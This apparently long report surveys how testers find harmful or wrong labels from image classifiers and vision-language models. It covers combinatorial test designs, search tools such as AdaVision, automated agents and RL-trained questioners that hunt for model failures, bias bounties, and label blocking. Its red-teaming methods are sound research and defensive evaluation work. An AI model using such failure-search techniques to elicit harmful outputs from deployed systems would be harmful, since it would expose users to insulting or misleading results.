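5. The classifier scores the pictures, and the program ranks the kinds by their median score. A low score for the correct label, or a high one for a particular wrong label, puts a kind near the top.

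The researchers first checked whether the generator produced what they asked for. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 kinds of picture, and generated 40,000 pictures. If every kind were equally common, each would make up 1% of the pictures. When the descriptions named the features, every kind made up at least 0.5%. When the researchers asked only for "an image of a car", some kinds made up less than 0.01%. They used CLIP to classify the pictures, and its labels matched the descriptions about 89% of the time.

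They also planted 20 known faults in a classifier built from CLIP. With 16 pictures of each kind, PromptAttack ranked the faults almost perfectly. It did better with an older version of Stable Diffusion than with two newer ones, which followed the descriptions less faithfully.

Then they looked for real faults. For minivans, they varied viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, and tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations. One classifier labelled 300 out of 1,000 pictures of a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as "snowplow". Changing any one of the features on its own did not mislead it. The researchers suggest this happened because snowplows are more often orange and in snow, and a rear view hides whether the vehicle has a plow.

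The same method applies to the "gorilla" error. Metzen and colleagues described people by age, gender, region, hair and background, and measured how often two classifiers labelled them "ape". They tested 1,371 of the 12,150 possible combinations, using about 22,000 pictures. Most combinations caused no problem, but for some, including old African men with long hair, a classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures "ape". This would be very hard to find in a random sample of uploads, and a tester who looked only at the average for Black people, or for old people, might have missed how high the error rate was.

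This is probably the best example of using combinations to find harmful labels. But the researchers already knew which label to look for, and they cite the Google Photos case as a reason for looking. Testers could have found "jungle gym" this way only if they had first included concentration camps among the backgrounds and playground equipment among the labels.

The ranking can also hide harm. It uses the median of 16 scores so that a few badly drawn pictures don't distort it, but this also means that up to seven of the 16 people could get an insulting label with little effect on the ranking. Even if none of the 16 pictures of some kind gets an insulting label, the calculation behind the rule of three excludes only rates above about 17% for that kind.

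### How generated pictures mislead

A generated picture may not match its description. If Stable Diffusion draws something that looks like a snowplow, a classifier that labels it "snowplow" is right, but the test wrongly records an error. Metzen and colleagues say there is no reliable way to spot such cases without a person checking the pictures, as in the tool AdaVision. They have some indirect evidence that this was not the main problem with the minivans. Another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, labeled only 1% of the same kind of picture as snowplows.

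Generated pictures can also make a classifier look better than it is. The researchers collected 16 real photos that matched the minivan description, and ConvNeXt-B called 6 of them snowplows, though it had made almost no such mistakes on the generated pictures. Sixteen photos is a small sample, but 6 of 16 is about 38%, far above 1%.

If the generator can't produce images of people from a marginalised group, the test can't show how the classifier labels them, and they may be the people most at risk of a harmful label. A particular arrangement of objects in a picture is also hard to specify in words. A covering array may therefore cover 100% of the descriptions while the pictures cover much less.

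### Combinations of labels

Photos usually contain several things, and a tagger may miss one of them because of what is next to it. *ATOM*, by Hu, Wu and colleagues, presented a tool in 2023 for testing taggers on combinations of labels. GIST-NJU's *A Combinatorial Interaction Testing Method for Multi-Label Image Classifier* describes a newer tool, LV-CIT, which applies covering arrays to the labels.

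Each label is a feature with two values, present or absent. The program builds an array that covers every combination of values for any two labels, while limiting the number of objects in each picture. It then makes new pictures by combining objects that another program has cut out of photos. Before using an object, the researchers check that the classifiers can recognise it alone, and a person checks that it is complete and easy to see. If a classifier later misses it in a combined picture, the other objects are a likely reason.

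The method has an advantage over most of the tests described so far because the tester knows which objects are in the picture and doesn't need a judge to identify them. That makes it promising for finding erasing, for instance whether the classifier drops "person" when someone is next to a horse or a truck.

The array is much less useful for finding insults, because it covers combinations of labels that are correct for the picture, while a harmful pair usually involves a label that isn't. It also grows quickly with the number of labels. The researchers used two collections with 20 and 80 labels, which have 190 and 3,160 pairs. A tagger with 10,000 tags has about 50 million pairs, and many of those tags, such as "sunset" or "graduation", have no object to cut out.

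### Residual failure

Another way to reduce the work is to test one or two changes at a time and predict the classifier's accuracy when more are combined. Arif and colleagues' program TestifAI does this. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third, and the changes act independently, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, when all three occur together. Changes often don't act independently, so TestifAI trains a second model to predict the results for three or four changes from tests with one or two. Across five tasks, its estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier.

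An average failure rate can be accurate without showing how the failures are spread across pictures. Suppose a tester tries 100 pictures under 400 conditions each and finds 200 failures, a failure rate of 0.5%. All 200 failures could come from one picture, or two could come from each of the 100 pictures.

In *M3-Test* (November 2026), Wan and Wang followed individual cases to see which of these happens. They tested vision-language models on questions about pictures, such as what colour something is. They made five kinds of change to the picture (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the question (typos, hitting a neighbouring key, confusing similar-looking characters, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters), each at four strengths. Every question therefore had one clean version, 20 versions with only the picture changed, 20 with only the wording changed, and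 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed.

Running all 441 versions of 1,500 questions on four models gave about 2.6 million answers. A program accepted exact matches with the reference answers, and a language model judged the others.

They then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 versions with a single change. An engineer might reasonably consider these safe. For one of them, the model correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or a few characters in the question were confused alone, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

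| Model | Questions that passed all 40 single-change tests | Share of these that failed some joint condition | Share of all their joint answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers were wrong, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one wrong answer because each question was attempted 400 times. If Qwen2.5-VL's errors had fallen at random, about 87% of its questions would have had at least one. The actual share is much lower because the errors cluster, averaging seven per affected question.

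Wan and Wang next asked what happens if an engineer adds some joint tests. An obvious choice is to combine the strongest version of each picture change with the strongest version of each wording change, which takes 25 tests. They measure the outcome in two ways:

- Discovery is the share of the affected questions that the extra tests find.
- Residual failure is the share of the questions that pass the extra tests but still fail under some condition the tests left out.

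For Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of the 540 questions were affected. Testing the 25 strongest combinations revealed 92 of them, a discovery rate of 59%. Of the 448 questions that passed all 25 tests, 63 failed under other combinations, a residual failure rate of 14%. The residual rate for Qwen3-VL was 11%. Using 100 tests, in which the two changes always had equal strength, reduced the residual rate to 8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL.

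A model can pass tests with the strongest changes and fail tests with weaker ones, partly because the program makes each strength separately. A weaker set of typos can therefore spoil a word that the stronger set leaves intact. Combining the strongest picture changes with the second-strongest wording changes would have caught more than half of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that the first 25 tests missed.

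Random errors by the models can't explain much of this. When Wan and Wang reran all of the Qwen models' joint failures, about 90% recurred, and 151 of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions failed again at least once. Mistakes by the judge are a somewhat bigger worry. They reviewed 71 cases in which a question counted as affected because of a single wrong answer, and fully supported 57. But these were the cases most likely to be mistaken.

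### Pairwise arrays against experience

Because Wan and Wang had the answers for all 400 conditions, they could simulate different ways of choosing 25 tests and count how many affected questions each would have found. Their pairwise arrays used four features: the type and strength of the picture change, and the type and strength of the wording change. Twenty-five tests are the fewest that can cover every pair of values, because the two types alone have 5 × 5 combinations.

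| How the tester chooses 25 joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays reached full pairwise coverage and beat random choice, but they missed over 40% of the affected questions. Even the best of the 64 designs did worse than testing the strongest changes first. Many failures depended on a particular combination of all four features, and only the full set of 400 conditions covers every such combination.

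The learned order ranks the 400 conditions by how often the other three models failed on them with different pictures. It works because models share weaknesses. For example, blur combined with wrong keys caused the highest rate of joint failures for both Qwen models. Similarly, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* identifies a difficult pairing of object and background on one set of images and finds that it is also difficult on another set and for other classifiers.

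Building the learned order from scratch took more than 300,000 runs of the other models for each Qwen model, so this approach makes most sense for a company that has already tested its earlier models in full. Keeping those results also helps the company find questions that an older model passed but a newer one fails. Qwen2.5-VL answered all 441 versions of 385 questions correctly. Qwen3-VL is newer and more accurate overall, but it failed at least one version of 78 of those questions.

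It is unclear how far these results apply to harmful labels. M3-Test measures ordinary mistakes under blur and typing errors, such as calling a black object brown, rather than insults. The four models are also fairly small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Still, a captioner could easily follow the same pattern, handling dim light and unusual clothing separately but demeaning someone when the two occur together. To measure this, a tester would need a way to judge harm instead of a list of correct answers, and probably far more images, because insults are rarer than wrong colours.

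Learning from other models may also work less well. Blur makes any picture harder to read, but a model's associations with different groups of people depend on its training data. For example, OpenAI's 2021 results for crime-related labels would have poorly predicted the results for one of the *DataComp* models.

### A percentage of a chosen list

Wan and Wang's figures depend on their list of 400 conditions. When they kept only three types of picture change and three of wording change, the average share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 28.7% to 16.4% on the same questions. The share also varied considerably with which three they kept. Adding conditions to the list could raise this share but not lower it. A residual failure of zero would therefore mean only that the model had no failures left on the listed conditions.

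The same is true of the four photos in the small covering array. They covered all 12 pairs of values, or 100%. Suppose someone reads about CLIP and red circles and adds a fourth feature, whether anyone has drawn a circle on the photo. There are now 24 pairs, and the four photos cover 18 of them, or 75%, because none has a circle. Coverage has fallen although neither the photos nor the classifier has changed. Two more photos, both with circles, could bring it back to 100%, but the tester had no reason to take them before someone thought of the circle.

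## Searching for failures with people and automated tools

A tester can write a random sampling plan or a covering array before seeing any results, but in a search, the tester uses each result to decide what to try next. Someone who sees an insulting label on a candlelit wedding photo can try more candlelit photos, then more weddings, and may soon find a group of pictures on which the classifier fails. This is a good way to find failures, including ones that nobody had planned to test for.

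But a search doesn't show how common the failures are in use. Suppose the tester tries 200 photos and 60 get harmful labels. That 30% failure rate applies only to the photos the tester picked, many of them because similar ones had already failed. If the classifier fails only on photos of candlelit weddings, and those make up one in 100,000 uploads, its failure rate in use is at most one in 100,000.

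*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the share of red-teaming attempts that succeed is a meaningful estimate only if the testers have said which inputs they are drawing from and what counts as a success. Otherwise, a success rate of 30% against one classifier and 10% against another may mean only that the first had better testers.

A single failure can still be strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproducible harmful output shows that the system can produce it, whereas when harm is rare, clean results provide almost no evidence about whether it can. If a company's limit for some label is zero, like Zunger's "never", one such error is enough to fail the classifier.

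### AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that helps people search. Looking for mistakes on stop signs goes like this:

1. The user describes a group of images in words, such as "stop sign".
2. CLIP turns the description into a list of numbers, and the tool retrieves the images with the most similar lists from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images.
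3. The model under test processes these images, and the user marks a few of the results as pass, fail or off-topic.
4. The tool picks up to three of the marked images, mixes their lists of numbers with the list for the description, and retrieves the images closest to the mixture. If the first failures were signs in snow, the next batch will probably contain more snow.
5. A small classifier, which the tool retrains after every round, moves likely failures to the top so that the user spends less time on successes.
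6. When the user has enough failures in one group, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. Its instructions include requests such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign", along with the groups that have failed most often so far.

The search moves towards failures because of how the tool picks images in the fourth step. The tool gives each marked image a score of 1 − *y* × *s*, where *s* is the model's confidence and *y* is 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. A failure with a confidence of 0.9 scores 1.9, and a pass with the same confidence scores 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to pick the failure.

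To measure how much this feedback helps, Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related subject. Sixteen tested an image classifier on bananas or brooms, 16 tested Google's object detector on bicycles or stop signs, and eight tested a captioner from Alibaba on scenes in kitchens or elementary schools. Each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a version that searched only for the words they typed, with no sorting or suggestions.

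Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. The researchers counted a group of images as a bug once a participant had found eight failures in it, or ten for the classifier and the captioner.

| | Full tool | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Participants who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

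The classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen countertop and "cauldron" for images with a witch's hat. Google's detector missed stop signs that were partly covered in snow. But 12 of the 40 people found no bugs even with the full tool, in models where others found several. A short search that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the bugs appeared in new pictures. They took 30 groups found with the tool, retrieved new pictures for each description and marked the first 50 that fitted it. The classifier failed on 28% of the new pictures, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photos of the same objects. An older classifier that nobody had searched for bugs failed on 57% of the new pictures. Domino, a program that clusters the errors in an existing test set and writes a caption for each cluster, produced groups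 with failure rates of only 7% to 9%, and many of its captions were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

The 28% is a fairer failure rate than the share of failures during the search, because nobody chose the new pictures for having failed. But it applies only to the pictures CLIP ranks closest to each description, and it doesn't measure how often people upload pictures like them.

### Repairs and blind spots

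A developer can use the failures to repair the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier (trained it a little further) on 20 images from each of the 30 groups. Its accuracy on other images from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary photos of the same objects raised accuracy on the groups to 82.5%, so the search accounted for about half of the improvement.

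A repair can also replace one error with another. The classifier had labelled lemons next to tea as "consomme", a clear soup, and fine-tuning could have fixed this by teaching it never to use that label. The researchers therefore tested the repaired model on 19 contrasting groups, including pictures of actual consommé, and found no loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned only one model, on six kinds of object. Captioners are harder to repair this way because marking a caption "fail" does not supply a better one.

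The search is limited by what CLIP can find. Gao and colleagues say that CLIP retrieves images less well as descriptions become more complicated, especially when they specify how several things relate to each other. A user who searches with such a description may see few relevant pictures and move on. CLIP may also not recognise some scenes at all. If it confuses photos of a concentration camp with photos of something else, a search for the camp will not find them. A classifier built on CLIP may well make the same mistake, so the tool could miss some of the errors that are most important to find.

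The image collection, LAION-5B, also has gaps, with plenty of everyday scenes from the web but no private albums. Its publisher took it offline at the end of 2023 after researchers found links to images of child abuse. A later version leaves out 2,236 links, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. That is a tiny part of 5.5 billion images, so a search of the new version should give similar results.

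### Programs that search by themselves

AdaVision needs a person to mark images and choose groups, and newer programs do one or both of these jobs themselves. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a classifier's errors by cause. Methods such as Domino rely on a separate model to describe each group, and Konforti and colleagues warn that these descriptions may be wrong or inherit that model's biases. CB-SLICE avoids this by using classifiers that first predict features people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a skin lesion image, and then use them to choose the label. The program can change one predicted feature at a time to find which ones cause the errors. But it works only for classifiers built this way, and it can't name a cause missing from the list of features.

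Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the whole investigation to an agent, a program in which a language model plans and runs experiments. Someone gives it a classifier and a label, and it tries to work out which features of a picture the classifier relies on:

1. The agent proposes a feature and tests it by generating pictures or editing existing ones, for instance by changing the colour of a suit.
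2. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and of others that should score low.
3. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
4. If the two sets of scores are too close together, the agent looks for what it missed and starts again, up to ten times.

In one case, the agent concluded that a classifier responded to teddy bears in educational settings. The test pictures with the highest scores showed a child playing with a teddy bear, so the agent revised its explanation.

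Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known faults to measure how well this works. One detected birds but gave a lower score if the bird was not on a beach. When the faults were strong, a language model given the right answers chose the agent's explanation over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

The advantage was larger for ten classifiers that relied on two features. When a high score required both features, the agent identified both in 80% of cases, while an earlier agent that didn't check its conclusions never did. When either feature was enough, the new agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. These percentages are rough because there were only five classifiers of each kind.

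The agent also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. A tagger that relies on the same cues could fail to tag a scientist who works outdoors as one. The agent doesn't assess whether this reliance is harmful, so a person still has to.

The agent did worse on faults that go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man is wearing the apron. The researchers suspect that the language model's prior expectations steer the search toward evidence that fits them. If so, the agent will be better at confirming a familiar bias than at finding an error like "jungle gym".

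In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions that another model gets wrong. The questioner sees a photo and writes questions about it, the model under test answers them, and a third model checks whether each question is fair and each answer is correct. The questioner earns a reward for each fair question that gets a wrong answer, and a larger one if the question differs from its earlier successes. The table compares searches for failures in the same small vision-language model.

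| Search | Fair questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner with no training | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier method | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained questioner, with a reward for variety | 47.6% | 126 |
| Trained questioner, with no reward for variety | 66.7% | 108 |

The highest failure rate came from a questioner that learned to repeat a few types of question, such as "How many…?". A company that compared the two searches by failure rate alone would choose the repetitive search, although it tested fewer skills than the search with a reward for variety.

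The failure rate also depends on how good the questioner is. When a newer model was tested, using a larger questioner raised the rate from 29% to 39%. But human reviewers agreed with the automatic evaluator on only 75% of the answers, so small differences may not mean much. The failures were ordinary mistakes about what a photo shows, not insults.

### When a search finds nothing

A clean search can be good evidence or no evidence at all, depending on what it would have found in a worse classifier. Kaur gives a formula for this. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the search finds a harmful label if the classifier is unacceptable, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one if the classifier is acceptable. A clean search multiplies the odds that the classifier is unacceptable by

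(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, finding nothing reduces the odds to one-ninth of what they were. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.85, it reduces them only to two-thirds, because the search usually finds something even in an acceptable classifier. A search that never tries photos of memorials has a *q*₁ close to zero for errors like labeling a memorial "jungle gym", so finding nothing leaves the odds almost unchanged.

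Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration, and in practice a tester would have to estimate them. One way is to plant faults in a classifier and count how many the search finds, as Li and colleagues did with their 130 classifiers and Metzen and colleagues did to test PromptAttack. But this measures only how well the search finds faults that somebody thought of planting.

### A thermometer labelled as a gun

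Outsiders have found several failures that companies missed. In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, tested Google's image-labelling service on photos of people holding thermometers. In *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Kayser-Bril explains that AlgorithmWatch chose hand-held thermometers because they had suddenly become common when many countries ordered temperature checks at stations and airports during the pandemic. Kayser-Bril says most vision systems had been trained on very few images of them and could not label them correctly.

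The service returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The two pictures could have differed in ways other than skin colour, so AlgorithmWatch also tried a picture of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer. The service labelled that picture "gun", but the label changed to "monocular" after someone put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand.

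Within three days, the service had stopped returning "gun" for the picture. Google apologised and said it had adjusted the confidence scores for firearms. It said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, an outside researcher who tried several images, also thought the error might not reflect a statistical bias.

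Both sides could be right. The overlay test is good evidence that the colour of the hand affected the label on that picture, although an overlay also changes the contrast. The test doesn't show how often the service mistakes objects for guns in pictures of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. That would require testing a large sample of both. The label was harmful either way, and Google changed the service without waiting for an error rate.

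A test plan from 2019 would probably not have included thermometers at railway stations. AlgorithmWatch thought of them because they were in the news.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter used to crop photos automatically with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. The crops could cut people out of a picture or favour some groups over others, even though the model returned no labels and so was not an image classifier.

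Users discovered the problem with Twitter's image cropping. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) includes a case in which Twitter cropped an image to show only a man called Madland. The paper describes how people come across a system's bad behaviour in ordinary use, then change how they use the system to understand it. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, users raised concerns in October 2020, and the company's study later confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021, Twitter began to show standard photos uncropped on phones.

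Yee, one of the researchers on that study, told Tech Brew that it was "pretty limited in scope" and had simplified race to Black and white (*Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision*, 2021). To find out what else was wrong, Twitter published the model and offered prizes for showing how it could do harm. The challenge ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and was open to anyone with an account on the security platform HackerOne (Twitter, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*).

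The winning entry used altered faces to show that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Another showed that it rarely selected people with white hair in group photos, and a third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Entrants also reported problems affecting veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities, groups that Twitter's earlier work had not covered.

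The entry *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* notes that others had already tested the model for race and gender, so its author looked for groups they had left out. The author tested for social class bias, using a collection of photos with income labels, and found that the model favored cheap rooms but expensive objects, a bias nobody would see in a single crop.

Twitter was already giving up automatic cropping, so the bounty had little effect on the product. The company said it would use the contest's scoring rules, which gave points for representational harms, in its own risk assessments. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the cropping model "relatively unimportant" and said users could already test it by posting pictures. For $7,000 in prizes, shared by five winners, Twitter learned in a week about several groups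 that its own researchers had not studied.

### Testers, instructions and time

A red team's findings depend partly on who is in it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that some harms arise, or become recognisable, only when someone uses a system in a particular way, so experts can miss them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that a company's choice of experts may be biased, while crowdworkers often lack time, computing power and relevant knowledge. It suggests that combining the two groups could help.

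Another approach is to recruit testers from the groups that a harm targets. *STAR* (2024) recruits red-teamers and annotators evenly across demographic groups and asks people to judge content about their own group. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduates of regional South Korean universities tested language models for prejudice against people like them. Many Koreans look down on these universities, a prejudice that a tester from another country might not know about.

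The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to work out what to ask. They also reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, although many felt they were protecting others. All 20 belonged to the group, so the study can't show how much more they found than outsiders would have. It does suggest that testers from affected groups could help find errors like "jungle gym", which someone whose family had been in a concentration camp would probably notice.

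Test plans don't always include harms that people know from lived experience. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that red teams rarely formalise these harms, such as misgendering or coded hate speech.

Instructions to testers can exclude some harms before the search begins. In the AdaVision study, Gao and colleagues told the people testing the captioner to ignore mistakes about gender and age, which was reasonable because the study was meant to find errors that would seriously mislead a blind user. But calling women "girls" was the most common of the four harms that Wang and colleagues counted in VinVL's captions, and these testers would have ignored it.

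Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much instructions affect the results of red-teaming language models. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways the set-ups differed, including how narrowly they defined the harm and whether they gave examples. They then wrote 45 versions of the instructions, gave them to an automated red-teamer and tested five models, keeping everything else the same. This produced 20,812 usable results.

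Attempts produced a harmful answer 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm, and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Choosing a different type of harm typically changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as choosing a different model did (1.31).

The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than they look, because all the instructions came from five templates that also differed in other ways. Some of the differences in the results probably also reflect the models' refusals, which don't occur with a tagger. For image classifiers, the most important conclusion from Feffer and colleagues is that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms left out of its instructions. They call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" and recommend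 publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them.

The length of a search also affects which failures it finds. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. The questioner that Jain and colleagues trained exploited mistakes about quantities early on, and turned to identity and unusual details only after the easier failures became less productive. If they had stopped the search early, they would have found many counting errors and few errors about who was in the picture.

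## Blocking labels, human review and monitoring after release

After the 2015 "gorilla" error, Google stopped its Photos app from using the word. Removing labels in this way can make a classifier safer without the developer having to find every picture that would trigger an error. A developer can also accept that some errors will happen and have people catch them, either before anyone acts on a label or after users complain.

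### Google's blocked primate labels

In 2018, Wired tested Google Photos with 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had removed "gorilla" from searches and tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

Searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" still worked well, and users could find capuchin monkeys if they left out the word "monkey". Wired also uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". The app could presumably still have labelled a person "baboon", which would have been just as insulting.

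By 2023, Google had blocked more of these words. The New York Times put together 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them with four companies' photo apps:

| App | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most animals, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape | Found most animals, but few primates |
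| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Too many results, in the same way |

The Google and Apple apps did find lemurs. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, but its block can be inferred fairly safely from the results. Forty-four images are too few to measure how well a search works, but they are enough to reveal a block if the same app finds cats and kangaroos. OneDrive failed that comparison, so its lack of results for gorillas is not evidence of a block.

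If a developer deletes "gorilla" from a tagger's list of labels, the tagger will never return it, even for kinds of image that nobody has thought of. Testing a sample cannot guarantee this, because even if a harmful label never appears in 30 million test images, it could still appear on one image in ten million. Blocking is probably the only practical way to meet Zunger's standard of "never", but it covers only the deleted word. Flickr's tagger labelled Black people "animal" as well as "ape", and a photo app that could not use "animal" would be much less useful.

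Google had also promised a more selective fix. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes an executive's 2015 plan to work on "words to be careful about in photos of people". A program could, for example, drop "gorilla" only when it also detects a person, which would keep the label on most zoo photos. But a classifier that mistakes a man for a gorilla may well have failed to recognise him as a person, in which case this rule would not remove the label, while a complete block would.

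A block also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the underlying model has improved. The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which identifies things in photos. Lens gave no label but returned similar pictures of other gorillas. The model could probably recognise the animal, but the test does not show whether it would still mistake a person for one. Google could privately count how often the blocked label would have appeared.

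### Thresholds and Facebook's small vocabulary

Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while", because people seldom need it and a mistake does a lot of harm.

The same reasoning can set a threshold for any label. Suppose that a correct label has a benefit of *B*, a wrong one does harm *H*, and the label has a probability *p* of being correct. Showing it does more good than harm on average if

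*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a wrong label is four times as bad as a correct one is good, a label is worth showing only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. If a wrong label is a million times as bad, that threshold rises to about 99.9999%. A classifier's scores are unlikely to be reliable at that level, so it is sensible to block the label.

Alt text is a written description of an image that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind user. When Facebook launched automatic alt text in 2016, the system used a short list of about 100 concepts and included a concept only if its confidence was at least 80%. A typical description was "Image may contain: two people, smiling, outdoor".

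With 100 labels and the 100 million kinds of image in the earlier example, there are 10 billion pairs instead of a trillion. That is still far too many to check, but someone can spend an hour on each label considering whom it might insult. A short list also partly protects against errors that nobody foresees. A system with no playground equipment on its list cannot label a concentration camp "jungle gym", even if its developers have never considered such photos. It could still label the camp "sport", as Flickr also did, if that word was on the list.

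The disadvantage is that the descriptions leave out a lot. "Two people, smiling" could describe a wedding, a reunion or a political meeting. In 2021, Facebook expanded the vocabulary to more than 1,200 concepts, which made the descriptions more useful but gave the company 12 times as many words to worry about.

High thresholds can also affect groups unequally. Suppose a classifier gives "person" a score of 95 for a bareheaded man and 78 for a woman in a headscarf. At a threshold of 55, both photos get the label, but at 80 only the man's does. The developer may have raised the threshold to avoid insulting anyone, but the missing label erases the woman, and a search for offensive words would not find the omission.

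### When removing a label erases a group

Katzman and colleagues describe this conflict. The simplest way to avoid reifying social groups is to remove the labels for them, which also makes people less visible to anyone who might use the labels for surveillance or violence. But removing a label rules out the simplest way to avoid erasing a group, which is to include its label and apply it correctly. Naming a group can also bring recognition of injustices it has suffered.

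Labels for objects and customs raise the same problem. A developer who worries that a tagger will put "menorah" on the wrong object can delete the label, but then real menorahs go unlabelled. If the tagger still labels Christian objects, deleting "menorah" excludes the Jewish users it was meant to protect.

Another remedy is to make labels equally common for different groups. Katzman and colleagues give the example of requiring photos of Black and white football players to receive similar labels. This may prevent stereotyping, but it can hide real differences in people's experiences.

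Wired's 2018 test of Google Photos shows how search works when a group has no usable labels. The magazine uploaded more than 10,000 images from face-recognition research and searched for "African american", which returned only one picture, of grazing antelope. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people, correctly sorted by gender. "Afro" and "African" worked somewhat better, but the results were mixed. Users would get the same results whether Google had blocked labels for race or had never trained the system to use them, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

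As Katzman and colleagues note, the right choice depends on what the classifier is for. A correct label has a larger benefit *B* in the threshold formula for blind users, because they cannot look at the picture. The threshold for "woman" or "wheelchair" should therefore be lower in alt text than in a photo app's automatic albums. Even "gorilla" is worth keeping in some products, and Wired noted that Google allowed some of its other machine-learning systems to detect gorillas.

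A product can sometimes use details supplied by its users instead of guessing them from a person's appearance. Katzman and colleagues object to systems that assign people to groups without their involvement, because this denies people the ability to identify themselves. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains that users can add details about a face in their albums, such as the person's gender or year of birth. The user probably knows the person, but the details are still not the person's own description. This approach also doesn't help a blind user who comes across a stranger's post.

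### Blocked words in search and free text

Google Photos kept its older search alongside the Gemini-based Ask Photos and, after users complained, made it easier to switch back to the older one, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Any block on primate labels therefore has to work in both searches.

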